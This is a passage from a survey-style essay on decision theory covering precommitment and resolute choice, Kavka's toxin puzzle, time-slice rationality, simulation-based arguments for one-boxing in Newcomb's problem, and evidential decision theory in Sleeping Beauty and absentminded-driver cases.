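The Binding Principle would excuse CDT here too, but causalists may not like its other consequences. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what they contain before choosing. An evidentialist takes both, and since the predictor foresees this, she usually gets only $1,000. Causalists use this case to show that evidentialists can end up poor too. But if an evidentialist could bind herself to one box before looking, she would, even if the predictor had decided before she was born, whereas a causalist would not, because binding herself then couldn't affect the prediction. So if we excuse every loss that binding would have prevented, we excuse the evidentialist's loss with transparent boxes, but not the causalist's loss in Newcomb's problem when the prediction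 is made too early for her to influence.

### Keeping to a plan without outside force

Binding oneself to a plan can mean having an extra act, like signing a contract, that leads directly to the plan's outcome, or having the willpower to carry out whatever one has planned. Meacham argues that willpower makes no difference to followers of standard decision theory, since an agent who carries out a plan the theory forbids is no longer following the theory.

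This is right about Eve, but a plan can still help when CDT is indifferent. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" on infinitely many of them. No single answer affects whether he wins, so CDT leaves him indifferent each time, and he could end up always saying "0". They think he would be irrational not to form an intention at the start to say "1" throughout, if he can and if it would make him more likely to do so. Keeping to this intention never requires him to act against CDT. The absentminded driver's best plan also leaves him indifferent at each junction, so a settled intention could help him too.

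Eve always has a positive reason to take the next slice, so she would need a stronger reason to keep to her plan. Edward McClennen offers one in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which contrasts *sophisticated* choosers with *resolute* ones. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and adopts the best plan that she expects to carry out, buying a commitment device if she has to. A resolute chooser adopts the plan with the best results and then acts on it because she has adopted it, even where she would have chosen differently without it. Her later self complies because both her earlier and later selves do better this way than under sophisticated choice.

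In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier describes a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate with her, even when she could gain by cheating them. If others can tell what she is like, they will make deals with her that they would refuse a cheat. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he applies a similar idea to one person's plans. Her later self should carry out a plan as long as she expects to do better by it than if she had never adopted it, even though dropping out now might be better still. By the same test, she needn't carry out a failed threat if doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

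Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives intentions a more modest role. An intention settles what the agent will do, so she doesn't have to deliberate again at every step and can arrange her other plans around it. She usually follows through because she doesn't reopen the question. For people with limited time and attention, a habit of not reconsidering without new information is very useful. But if she does reconsider, her earlier intention doesn't give her an additional reason to act. A causal decision theorist can accept most of this. The habit of not reconsidering would keep Eve in the Garden if she stopped thinking about apples after a million slices, but not if she asked herself whether to have one more.

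Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* doesn't require a remembered plan or any willpower. It tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. She ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem she might face. The value of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a way the world might be, iu(wᵢ) is the value she initially gives it, and ic(wᵢ : CS) is her initial credence in it on the supposition that she follows the strategy. This supposition can be read causally or evidentially. She then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. She keeps to the strategy later because she judges every choice by the same initial credences and values. She can still respond to what she learns, since a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. Meacham prefers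 to define "initial" credences as those she ought to have before she has any evidence, so that the best strategy doesn't depend on what she happened to believe first.

In Satan's Apple no strategy is best, so Meacham allows Eve any strategy whose value is close enough to the upper limit of 1. Once she has taken enough slices, she may stop, but she may also take one more, because another acceptable strategy stops one slice later. The awkward result is that she could go on forever without taking a slice the theory forbids, although no acceptable strategy has her take them all. Meacham acknowledges that his theory only permits her to stop, whereas rules like McClennen's, Gauthier's and Bratman's require her to stop if she has planned to. Her plan can set a definite stopping point, such as a million slices, even though the number is arbitrary.

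### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka devised a case in 1983 that tests these accounts. As Somers (2010) describes it in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, a billionaire offers to pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in your account hours earlier. Kavka rules out outside help, such as a contract that penalises you for not drinking.

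In the afternoon, drinking would cause a day of illness and nothing else, so under CDT you shouldn't drink. You can work this out before midnight, and it is hard to see how you could intend to do something that you are sure you won't do. Kavka concluded that we can't form an intention simply because having it would benefit us, and that we also need a reason to do what we intend.

The puzzle still arises when the mind-reader is fallible. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, models a billionaire with an imperfect lie detector, and puts the accuracy of present methods at roughly 70 to 80 per cent. At 75 per cent, someone who truthfully says she intends to drink would collect $750,000 on average, and someone who says so falsely would collect $250,000, so a sincere intention is still worth $500,000.

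A resolute chooser can collect the money. She expects to drink the toxin because she has planned to, so she can sincerely intend it, and the next afternoon she drinks it. Gauthier's test gives the same result, since she is better off with a million dollars and a day of illness than if she had never formed the intention. Bratman thinks a rational agent wouldn't drink. In later work he suggests that it makes sense to stick to a plan if one would regret abandoning it. This gives someone a reason to keep a resolution to have only one glass of wine with dinner, but nobody who kept the money and poured the toxin away would regret it.

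The evidential version of cohesive decision theory recommends drinking, because people whose strategy is to drink nearly always get the money. The causal version recommends drinking only if the intention at midnight counts as an effect of the strategy, since the drinking comes too late to affect the payment.

The agents who collect the money and then drink have therefore stopped following CDT, at least for that afternoon. They also suffer a day of pain that benefits no one. Meacham concedes that his own theory has similar drawbacks. In its evidential form, it implies that an agent who can see $1,000,000 in one transparent box and $1,000 in the other should leave the $1,000. It also implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar whose atmosphere she enjoys, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she believes she will probably drink once she is there.

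One can accept resolute choice for Eve and still refuse to drink the toxin. Each of Eve's refusals is useless by itself, but together they keep her in the Garden. Drinking the toxin achieves nothing, even in combination with the agent's other actions.

### Moments and lives

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, holds that an agent can ruin herself as Eve does without doing anything irrational. In his view, the requirements of rationality apply to a person at a moment, which he calls a *time-slice*, rather than to her whole life.

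His argument depends on what counts as an option. He says that what someone rationally ought to do can guide her only if her options are things she can do and believes she controls, and only if they depend solely on her present beliefs and desires. Only the decisions she can make now meet these conditions. Eve can *decide* now to take a million slices and then stop, but she can't now carry out the whole sequence. On his view, it is therefore a mistake to say that she ought, or ought not, to perform the sequence. She can be criticised only if one of her decisions was irrational when she made it.

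Hedden compares such cases to a Prisoner's Dilemma between earlier and later selves. In an example he takes from Derek Parfit, a young Russian nobleman with left-wing views knows he will be equally right-wing by middle age. At 60 he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give another $50,000 to right-wing ones. The two gifts would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both. But at each age he prefers to make his own gift whatever he does at the other, so he makes both. We don't call two prisoners irrational as a pair when they both defect, and Hedden thinks we should treat the nobleman's two selves the same way.

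Hedden still thinks the nobleman is irrational at 20 if he believes he can settle at that age what he will do at 60, and fails to do so. Hedden also thinks that some preferences that lead to predictable losses are irrational for independent reasons. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple can't have good reasons for all three preferences, but the loss itself doesn't show that anything is wrong with them. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* reaches a related conclusion about Eve. A swindler could exploit her much as he could exploit someone with circular preferences, yet her preferences have no obvious defect. If neither binding nor a better account of deliberation solves the problem, her case counts against the general practice of inferring irrationality from exploitability.

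A resolute chooser can reply that Eve does badly by the standards she holds at every moment. Unlike the nobleman's two selves, who want different things, all of Eve's selves want her to stay in the Garden, so she can keep to her plan without sacrificing herself for a stranger with other values. A causal decision theorist also has to pay for outside constraints, such as the $300,000 contract, that a resolute agent can do without.

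Hedden's account of options is consistent with this reply. After a million slices, the resolute Eve, like anyone else, can decide to take the next slice or decide to refuse it. She decides to refuse it because of a plan that she now remembers and still accepts, so her decision depends on her present state of mind, as Hedden requires. Hedden and the resolute chooser disagree about whether the plan gives her a reason to refuse, and an account of her options can't settle that. Hedden gets his result by adding that she should choose the decision with the highest expected utility, which the resolute chooser denies.

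However, if someone asks her what good it does to refuse this particular slice, she has to admit that it does none. Meacham faces a similar complaint about cohesive decision theory, which is that an agent should do what looks reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. He answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" already means maximising expected utility by her current credences. That is fair, but a causalist can also say that an argument begs the question if it assumes plans give reasons.

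Some philosophers take a third position, which Hedden mentions but doesn't adopt. They hold that being rational includes being able to bind one's later self by deciding. Hedden comes close to this when he allows that, if weakness of will is a failure of rationality, we can criticise a person for being unable to control her later selves. But weakness of will means acting against one's own judgement, and Eve takes the next slice because she judges, correctly by the causal standard, that it is the better choice. Showing that she is at fault would require showing that this standard is wrong, and more willpower wouldn't help her while she still accepts it.

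## Whether the agent might be the predictor's simulation

Once the predictor has filled Newcomb's boxes, a causal decision theorist gains nothing by committing to take only one, because the commitment can't change what is inside. But if the predictor works by simulating her, she may not know whether the boxes have been filled yet. A good simulation of her would seem to see the same boxes and think the same thoughts. For all she knows, she might be the simulation, in which case her choice will cause the predictor to put in the million or leave it out. She could then take one box for purely causal reasons.

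Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, says the case for taking both boxes would convince him, except that philosophers have overlooked how the predictor makes its prediction. The only plausible method he can see is to measure the participant's brain and simulate it in detail. If consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, the simulation is conscious too. Neal had written up the idea about twenty years earlier, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, arrived at it independently.

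### One-boxing for causal reasons

Suppose the predictor runs one simulation and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The agent gives probability 1/2 to being the simulation and 1/2 to being the real person. Halfers and thirders can agree on this, since both choices are certain to take place. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes a gain of $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate, taking one box is then worth

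0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

more than taking both. She doesn't need to be anywhere near 1/2 for this to work. With these sums, one box comes out ahead if her credence in being the simulation is above about one in a thousand.

The argument assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to have the money. Neal supposes that she has sympathy for the real person, or that she meant to give the money to charity all along. Aaronson assumes that her goal is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world. A simulated agent who cared only about what happened to herself would have no reason to take one box.

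If the simulated and real agents share the goal, the total payoff is $1,000,000 if the simulated agent takes one box, plus $1,000 if the real one takes both. Each choice adds a fixed amount regardless of the other. The opaque box hides the simulated choice from the real agent, so neither choice affects what the other chooser knows. The game is therefore additive by Conitzer's definition, and his result implies that a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest *ex ante* expected payoff. Applying his result here is an inference from the definition, and Cooper and colleagues derive one-boxing from a more general argument. If the agent takes one box with probability p in both places, her expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). This increases linearly with p, so taking one box with certainty is the only CDT equilibrium.

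### A predictor who is right three times in four

A fallible predictor may not need to simulate anyone every time. Cooper and colleagues model one who is right 75 per cent of the time as follows. The predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box at random, with probability 1/2. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if she takes one box. Judged beforehand,

- one box: 0.75 × 1,000,000 = $750,000
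- both boxes: 0.25 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $251,000

The agent now faces the boxes once after heads and twice after tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A halfer gives tails 1/2 and splits it equally between being the simulation and being the real agent, so her credence in being the simulation is 1/4. A thirder's is 1/3. Both take one box, because the expected gain over taking two is 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000 = $249,250 for the halfer and 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about $332,667, for the thirder.

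The thirder's figure is exactly two-thirds of the *ex ante* difference of $499,000. The halfer's figure isn't proportional to that difference, and for some smaller prizes it leads her to make the worse choice. If the opaque box holds $2,500 when full, taking it alone is worth $1,875 *ex ante* and taking both boxes is worth $1,625. But the halfer calculates the advantage of taking one box as 1/4 × 2,500 − 3/4 × 1,000 = −$125, so she takes both.

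The halfer's advice also depends on where the predictor's mistakes come from. Neal remarks that the predictor could always run an accurate simulation and still have a high error rate if a careless assistant introduced errors afterwards. Suppose the assistant reverses one result in four. The agent now always chooses twice, once in the simulation and once in reality, so halfers and thirders both give 1/2 to being the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box raises the chance of a full box from 1/4 to 3/4, which is worth $1,250 with the smaller prize. If she is real, taking one box loses $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore 1/2 × 1,250 − 1/2 × 1,000 = $125. The halfer takes one box from this predictor and both from the other, although their predictions are equally reliable. The thirder takes one box from each.

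### A twin who responds unevenly

In these cases the chance of a full box rises in a straight line with the probability of one-boxing. Other dependences are less tidy. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by keeping quiet or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora takes a drug that prevents new memories and faces the choice twice. If she defects on either occasion, it counts as defection. Dorothea's payoffs are

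| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is 1/6 when p is 0, 1/2 when p is 1/2, and 5/6 when p is 1. Theodora leans the same way as Dorothea but never fully decides.

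Three simulated choices reproduce this curve. Suppose that at each awakening Theodora simulates Dorothea three times, independently, and looks at what the majority does. She does the same with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. The chance that at least two of the three simulations cooperate is M = 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability

(5/6)M + (1/6)(1 − M) = 1/6 + (2/3)M = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

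With two awakenings, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder is 6/7 confident that she is in one of Theodora's simulations.

If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her vote then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that awakening by 2/3. This is worth 3 to the real Dorothea, provided Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening, which has probability F(p). Multiplied together, these come to 4p(1 − p)F(p), so her expected gain from cooperating is

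6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

This is one-seventh of the slope of her *ex ante* payoff, 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². The slope is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88, and negative at p = 0.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | *Ex ante* payoff | CDT equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

CDT now permits the best policy, but it also permits the worst, at 0.36, and always defecting, which is what Dorothea would have done without considering simulations. It permits always defecting because, if the other simulations all defect, one vote for cooperation never changes the majority.

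### From polynomials to smooth curves

This method works only if some number of sampled choices can reproduce the dependence exactly. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if the dependence can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts with no negative coefficients. Dorothea's curve has a minus sign, but it meets this condition when written in powers of p and 1 − p. Whenever such a sampling model exists, the policies that CDT permits, given thirding, are again those that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, so they include the best policy.

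Some simple polynomials fail the test. Suppose a twin cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), so she always defects when p is 0 and always cooperates when p is 1/2. If she works from N simulations, she must defect whenever all of them defect, because at p = 0 they all defect and she must too. But at p = 1/2 all N defect with probability 1/2ᴺ, so she can't be certain to cooperate.

When no exact model is available, an approximate one may be enough. In a second version of the story, Dorothea's own medication makes her choose at random one time in five, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), which no polynomial equals. But Theodora could sample Dorothea's choice many times and substitute the fraction that cooperated for p in the formula. As she takes more samples, her probability of cooperating gets closer to the true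 curve. Cooper and colleagues prove that for any continuous dependence, such approximations have permitted policies that approach the best policies of the original problem. In this example, with enough samples, Dorothea's only permitted policy is to cooperate, which is also the best policy.

The approximations must be chosen with some care, because a curve can stay close to the true one and still have many tiny wiggles. Each wiggle can create an extra CDT equilibrium, so a badly chosen sequence of approximations can lead to almost any policy. But *every* sequence of approximations has permitted policies that lead to the best policies.

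When the dependence is differentiable, meaning its curve has a definite slope everywhere, the paper drops the sequence. CDT considers only single departures from a policy, so the agent's beliefs only need to give the correct slope at the policy she expects to follow. One way to do this is to let the number of simulations vary with the policy. The other, which the paper calls *generalised generalised thirding*, is defined without reference to simulations.

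It starts from anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as a twin or a predictor. Let F be the probability that this dependant cooperates, and suppose the agent shifts a small fraction ε of her policy towards an act a. One chooses a weight ρ and a response τ(a), which is itself a probability of cooperating, so that to a first approximation F changes by

ε × ρ × (τ(a) − F)

The agent's credence in being the dependant is proportional to ρ times the expected number of times the dependant acts. If she is the dependant, she supposes that doing a makes the dependant cooperate with probability τ(a). If the dependant is an exact copy of her, the weight ρ can be 1 and the copy can do whatever she does, which gives ordinary thirding again.

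In the second version, the paper gives the medicated Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2. Theodora acts twice, so Dorothea's credence that she is Dorothea is 0.8 / (0.8 + 4) = 1/6. If she is Theodora at one awakening, cooperating raises the chance of double cooperation by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. Her expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, whatever p is, so she cooperates. The same general theorem applies, so the permitted policies always include the best one.

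### Where no beliefs will do

If the dependence is discontinuous, the result fails for every reasonable theory of self-locating belief. Cooper and colleagues count a theory as reasonable only if it gives some credence to being any exact copy of the agent that has a chance of existing, treats choosing an act in that copy's position as making the copy more likely to perform it, and gives no credence to situations that have no chance of arising. They prove that some problem with a discontinuous dependence has a single best policy that CDT forbids under every such theory.

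In a Newcomb problem with two clerks, for example, each clerk can read off the agent's probability of taking one box and approves the million if this probability is at least 0.9. The box stays empty only if both refuse. The best policy is to take one box with probability exactly 0.9, which brings in the million and, one time in ten, an extra $1,000. Both clerks are then certain to approve. If the agent is one clerk's model of her, her choice makes no difference, because the other clerk approves anyway. If she is the real agent, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. So taking both looks strictly better as long as she gives any credence to being real, and under CDT she should abandon the policy. If approval instead rose steeply but smoothly with her probability, the best policy would leave each clerk a small chance of refusing, and when one refused, the other's verdict would decide whether the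 box was filled.

The theorems also require the agent and her copies to randomise independently. Suppose the seller in the Adversarial Offer simulates the buyer once and puts $3 in a box that the simulation didn't buy. The best policy is then to pick a box by a coin toss independent of the simulation's, and CDT with thirding permits only this policy. If the two coins always land the same way, the best policy is to buy nothing. But as in the original offer, at least one box always looks worth buying to the real buyer. If he is the simulation and the real buyer buys nothing, his choice doesn't affect the payoff, so any credence in being real favours buying a box. The simulation argument therefore doesn't solve CDT's problem when the seller can foresee how the buyer's coin will land.

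### Permitting the best policy without choosing it

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor 2016) had already proved a similar result for exact copies. "SIA" is the self-indication assumption, another name for thirding, and "UDT" here means choosing the policy with the highest *ex ante* payoff. In a memoryless environment, the agent sees only her present situation and chooses on that basis. Such an environment can represent Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

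As a reader pointed out, Piccione and Rubinstein had proved the same result for absentminded agents in 1997. Taylor's proof, like theirs, is based on how a small change in policy affects the *ex ante* payoff.

Her framework also covers transparent boxes, where Conitzer's definition no longer applies because the simulated choice determines what the real agent sees. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent looking at a full box, and fills the real box only if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000. An agent who sees a million dollars then can't be sure that it exists, because she may be the simulation. If she expects to leave the $1,000, she is equally likely to be simulated or real, and leaving it is worth 1/2 × 999,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = $499,000 more than taking it. CDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000, even though she can see it.

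Taylor says that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for the best policy, for the same reason that players with a common interest can be stuck in a poor equilibrium. This problem can even prevent one-boxing. Suppose a cautious predictor runs two simulations and fills the opaque box only if both take one box. An agent who expects to take both boxes everywhere is 2/3 confident that she is simulated, but she also expects the other simulation to take both. Her own choice therefore can't fill the box, so she takes both and leaves with $1,000. Taking one box everywhere is also a CDT equilibrium, and it is worth a thousand times as much. Against an agent who never randomises, this predictor is as reliable as one who runs a single simulation.

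In Taylor's terms, choosing the best policy therefore means following CDT with thirding, plus some way to ensure that the result is best overall and not just locally. Changing the agent's beliefs about where it is doesn't provide a way to ensure this.

### Whether a prediction contains anyone

A predictor can be reliable without simulating the agent. With the standard payoffs in Newcomb's problem, a reliability just above 50 per cent is enough to make one-boxing the better policy, and a psychologist might achieve that with a questionnaire. An agent who knew she had been predicted this way would have no reason to think she might be the predictor's simulation.

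Aaronson argues that predicting an agent's choice almost perfectly requires a copy of her. A person can base her choice on any thought. She might recall an old argument at summer camp, count the letters in a few words from it, get 27, and take one box because the number is odd. Anyone who can reliably predict her choice must therefore be able to predict everything that might influence it, and he defines a copy of her as anything that can do this. Readers objected that the predictor only has to get one choice right, which might depend on a small part of the brain, and that people can't base a decision on just anything. One added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether someone accepted it. These objections seem right about most people, who decide what to do in Newcomb's problem for a handful of familiar reasons.

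Neal says that anyone who wants the problem taken seriously as a paradox should at least hint at how accurate prediction could work without simulation or backward causation. This demand is fair if the predictor is almost never wrong, but the arithmetic of the paradox also works with a less accurate predictor.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if nobody is being simulated. One of their justifications is that whether she identifies with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. If she believes that it will do exactly what she does, perhaps she should treat it as an exact copy of herself. This has some appeal when the predictor uses a detailed model of her brain, but their general method applies to anything that her policy is evidence about, whatever the mechanism. For example, if the predictor works from her genes,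 she would have to give some credence to being the process that reads them.

The agent would also have to set aside evidence about who she is. Suppose the twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear differently coloured shoes. A twin who can see her own shoes would ordinarily conclude that she isn't her sister, and under CDT she would then defect. Cooper and colleagues let her give credence to being someone with different observations, because CDT may otherwise rule out the best policy.

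### Beliefs chosen for their results

For that reason, someone might complain that the beliefs were chosen to produce the right answer. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they are looking for beliefs that "*justify* good policies", but they restrict which beliefs are allowed. A theory of self-locating belief may not take the payoffs into account, so the agent can't adjust her credences to the size of the prizes. The beliefs she has under her policy must be correct about the effects of small departures from it, and the policy must be the best she can do given those beliefs. Generalised generalised thirding also meets both of their conditions for a reasonable theory. No theory that meets those conditions succeeds with every discontinuous dependence, so the approach can't be used to defend any policy one likes.

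These constraints still allow many different credences about who one is. In the second version of the twins' story, one acceptable set of beliefs makes Dorothea 1/6 confident that she is herself. Another, which models Theodora as sampling her once at each awakening, makes her 1/3 confident when she expects to cooperate. In the first version, Theodora could run a fourth simulation and ignore it, which would reduce Dorothea's credence in being herself from 1/7 to 1/9. The permitted policies are the same in each case. This is convenient for someone who only wants a decision, but it is strange that a question about who one is has so many equally good answers.

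Cooper and colleagues also consider a more direct model, in which a predictor with the agent's source code reads off her probabilities instead of sampling her choices. If she thinks she might be the predictor, she could suppose that whatever policy she adopts goes directly into the dependence function. They find this unpromising, partly because its advice isn't intuitive and it rules out the best policy in a version of the Adversarial Offer. In giving the second reason, they judge beliefs by the choices they lead to. Conitzer had warned against this in his discussion of Three Awakenings, where a causal decision theorist earned more with credences that were plainly wrong.

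The complaint is weak when the predictor actually runs copies of the agent. She then has ordinary grounds for thinking that she may be one of them, and there are arguments for thirding that don't involve Newcomb's problem. The complaint is much stronger against giving credence to being a gene test or a sister in different shoes, which nobody would propose except to make CDT's advice agree with the best policy.

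## Evidential decision theory: one choice as evidence of the others

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) takes account of what a simulation or her sister does if her own choice is evidence about theirs, even if she doesn't think she might be either of them. For the same reason, EDT recommends that each twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate.

In Three Awakenings, Beauty receives $200, $300, $0 or $100 for zero, one, two or three presses of Right, and she is convinced that subjects press the same button every time. She should therefore expect to press Left at every awakening and receive $200 if she presses Left now, and to receive $100 if she presses Right. So she presses Left, as Conitzer notes. Whichever button she presses, she gives no probability to the $300 and $0 payments that made Right look attractive to a causal decision theorist.

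If Beauty can randomise and treats the probability she chooses now as the one she uses every day, she presses Right with probability 0.146, which maximises her expected payoff at $220.71. CDT also permits always pressing Right, but she rejects this because she expects it to pay only $100.

Under evidential decision theory, Beauty also no longer loses money by having correct beliefs. In the version with a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time, a causal decision theorist earned more by getting the probabilities backwards. An evidential Beauty with correct credences assigns each button the *ex ante* value of always pressing it, which is $201 for Left and $99 for Right, so she presses Left.

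### How strong the evidence has to be

Beauty needs a reason to think that her present press is evidence about the others. Briggs argues that she has the same beliefs and desires at indistinguishable awakenings, since any difference would let her tell the awakenings apart. If she also uses the same decision procedure, and her beliefs, desires and procedure determine her choice, she must choose the same way each time.

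Real choosers may be less consistent. Suppose, as in the causal argument for Right, that her other two presses match each other. Let x be the probability that both are Left if she presses Left now, and y the probability that both are Left if she presses Right now. The two buttons are then worth, in dollars,

- Left: 200x
- Right: 300y + 100(1 − y) = 100 + 200y

so Left is better only if x − y is greater than 1/2. The table gives some examples in which the other presses are equally likely to match the present one whichever button she chooses.

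| Chance that the others match the present press | Left now | Right now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 | $100 |
| 90% | $180 | $120 |
| 75% | $150 | $150 |
| 60% | $120 | $180 |
| 50% | $100 | $200 |

When the correlation is weak, EDT recommends Right, just as CDT does. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 51 per cent of the time is good enough for one-boxing, because the possible gain is a thousand times the possible loss. Here the sums are similar in size, so Beauty needs much stronger evidence. (If the other presses needn't match each other, Left can be better without any correlation, because pressing Right is costly when exactly one of the others is Right.)

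Self-knowledge can also weaken the evidence. Suppose Beauty's finger slips on 1 per cent of presses, and she has already noticed that she intends to press Right. She can then be about 98 per cent sure that her other two presses are Right, and if she saw her finger land on Left, she would conclude only that it had slipped. Right is worth about $92 more to her than Left. If she has instead noticed an intention to press Left, her other presses are almost certainly Left, and Right is again worth about $92 more. EDT therefore leads her to press Left only if she compares the buttons before she knows which one she is inclined to press.

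### Counting the same awakenings twice

Even when the correlation is perfect, EDT can give bad advice if some coin results lead to more awakenings than others. In Shaw's Waking Game, the agent wakes once after heads and four times after tails. Always pressing Left pays $400 after heads and $100 after tails, while always pressing Right pays $200 either way. An evidential thirder values Left at 1/5 × $400 + 4/5 × $100 = $160, so she presses Right, although Left is worth $250 *ex ante*. The $400 and $100 are already totals for the whole experiment, but she gives the tails total four times as much weight because tails leads to four times as many awakenings.

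Conitzer gives a simpler example, which he credits to an anonymous reviewer. Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Left adds 5 to her total at a heads awakening, and Right adds 2 at each tails awakening. Judged on Sunday,

- always Left: 1/2 × 5 = 5/2
- always Right: 1/2 × (2 + 2) = 2

An evidential thirder who has just woken up calculates

- Left: 1/3 × 5 = 5/3
- Right: 2/3 × (2 + 2) = 8/3

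and chooses Right. The second tails awakening has entered her calculation twice. It raised her credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3, and it also doubled what she expects to win after tails. A causal thirder avoids this because she counts only the 2 at stake in her present choice. She values Right at 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, which is less than 5/3, and chooses Left.

Briggs turns the same error into a Dutch book. With a margin of $1 on each bet, the bets are

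| Coin | Bet on Sunday | Bet at each awakening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +$17 | −$19, once | −$2 |
| Tails | −$14 | +$6, twice | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to anyone who thinks the coin is fair. On waking, an evidential thirder values the second bet at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67. She accepts it every time she wakes and, with the Sunday bet included, loses a total of $2 however the coin lands.

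The absentminded driver, whose best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, can make a similar mistake. Piccione and Rubinstein report an approach that the economist Barton Lipman described, in which the driver assumes that the policy he picks now will also apply at any later junction, instead of treating his choice at the other junction as fixed.

Suppose he currently continues with probability p and considers raising it slightly. If he is at the first junction, the change affects the whole trip, so his expected payoff changes at the rate 4 − 6p. If he is at the second, continuing pays 1 instead of 4, so it changes at the rate −3. Weighting these by the thirder's credences of 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p) gives

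[(4 − 6p) − 3p] / (1 + p) = (4 − 9p) / (1 + p)

This is zero at p = 4/9, so that is the only policy he would not want to change on reaching a junction. That policy is worth 4 × 4/9 − 3 × (4/9)², or about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the best policy. He exits too often because he counts the loss from continuing at the second junction twice. The rate 4 − 6p already includes that loss as −3p, and he subtracts another 3p in case he is at the second junction now.

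This driver holds fixed his credences about where he is while he considers other policies. Strictly, an evidential thirder would let them vary with the policy, since a driver who usually exits is less likely to be at the second junction. This correction changes p to about 0.53 and the payoff to about 1.28, which is still less than 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein take 4/9 seriously. They imagine a computer program that computes the driver's policy and lets him, at each junction, keep it or replace it with another fixed probability of continuing. Suppose the program has chosen 2/3, and he believes that he would have kept it at any earlier junction. He values keeping it at 8/5 and replacing it with 1/3 at 9/5, so he has a reason to replace it. If the program has chosen 4/9, he never has a reason to replace it. They add that a different test that 4/9 fails is easy to devise, and they conclude that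 the model is ambiguous about what the driver can decide.

### Matching the belief rule to the decision theory

EDT needs a belief rule that doesn't count awakenings, because its calculation of a choice's value already includes them. Briggs shows this with a calculation. Let Cr(W) be Beauty's credence in a possible world W before she counts awakenings, N_W the number of times she wakes there, and X_W what a single bet pays there. Suppose she has the same information and gets the same bet each time she wakes.

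A causal thirder gives W a credence proportional to Cr(W) × N_W and counts one payment of X_W. An evidential halfer gives W a credence of Cr(W) and counts N_W payments of X_W. Both accept the bet exactly when

Σ_W Cr(W) × N_W × X_W > 0

This sum is the *ex ante* expected total from accepting at every awakening. Briggs proves that an agent who bets this way is immune to Dutch books, whichever pairing of decision theory and credence rule leads her to do so. A causal halfer omits N_W, and an evidential thirder in effect uses N_W squared.

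Suppose Left pays h at a heads awakening and Right pays t at each of n tails awakenings. The table shows when each kind of agent chooses Left, and what she does in the two examples where tails leads to two awakenings.

| | Chooses Left when | h = 3, t = 2 | h = 5, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | h > nt | Right | Left |
| Causal thirder | h > nt | Right | Left |
| Evidential halfer | h > nt | Right | Left |
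| Causal halfer | h > t | Left | Left |
| Evidential thirder | h > n²t | Right | Right |

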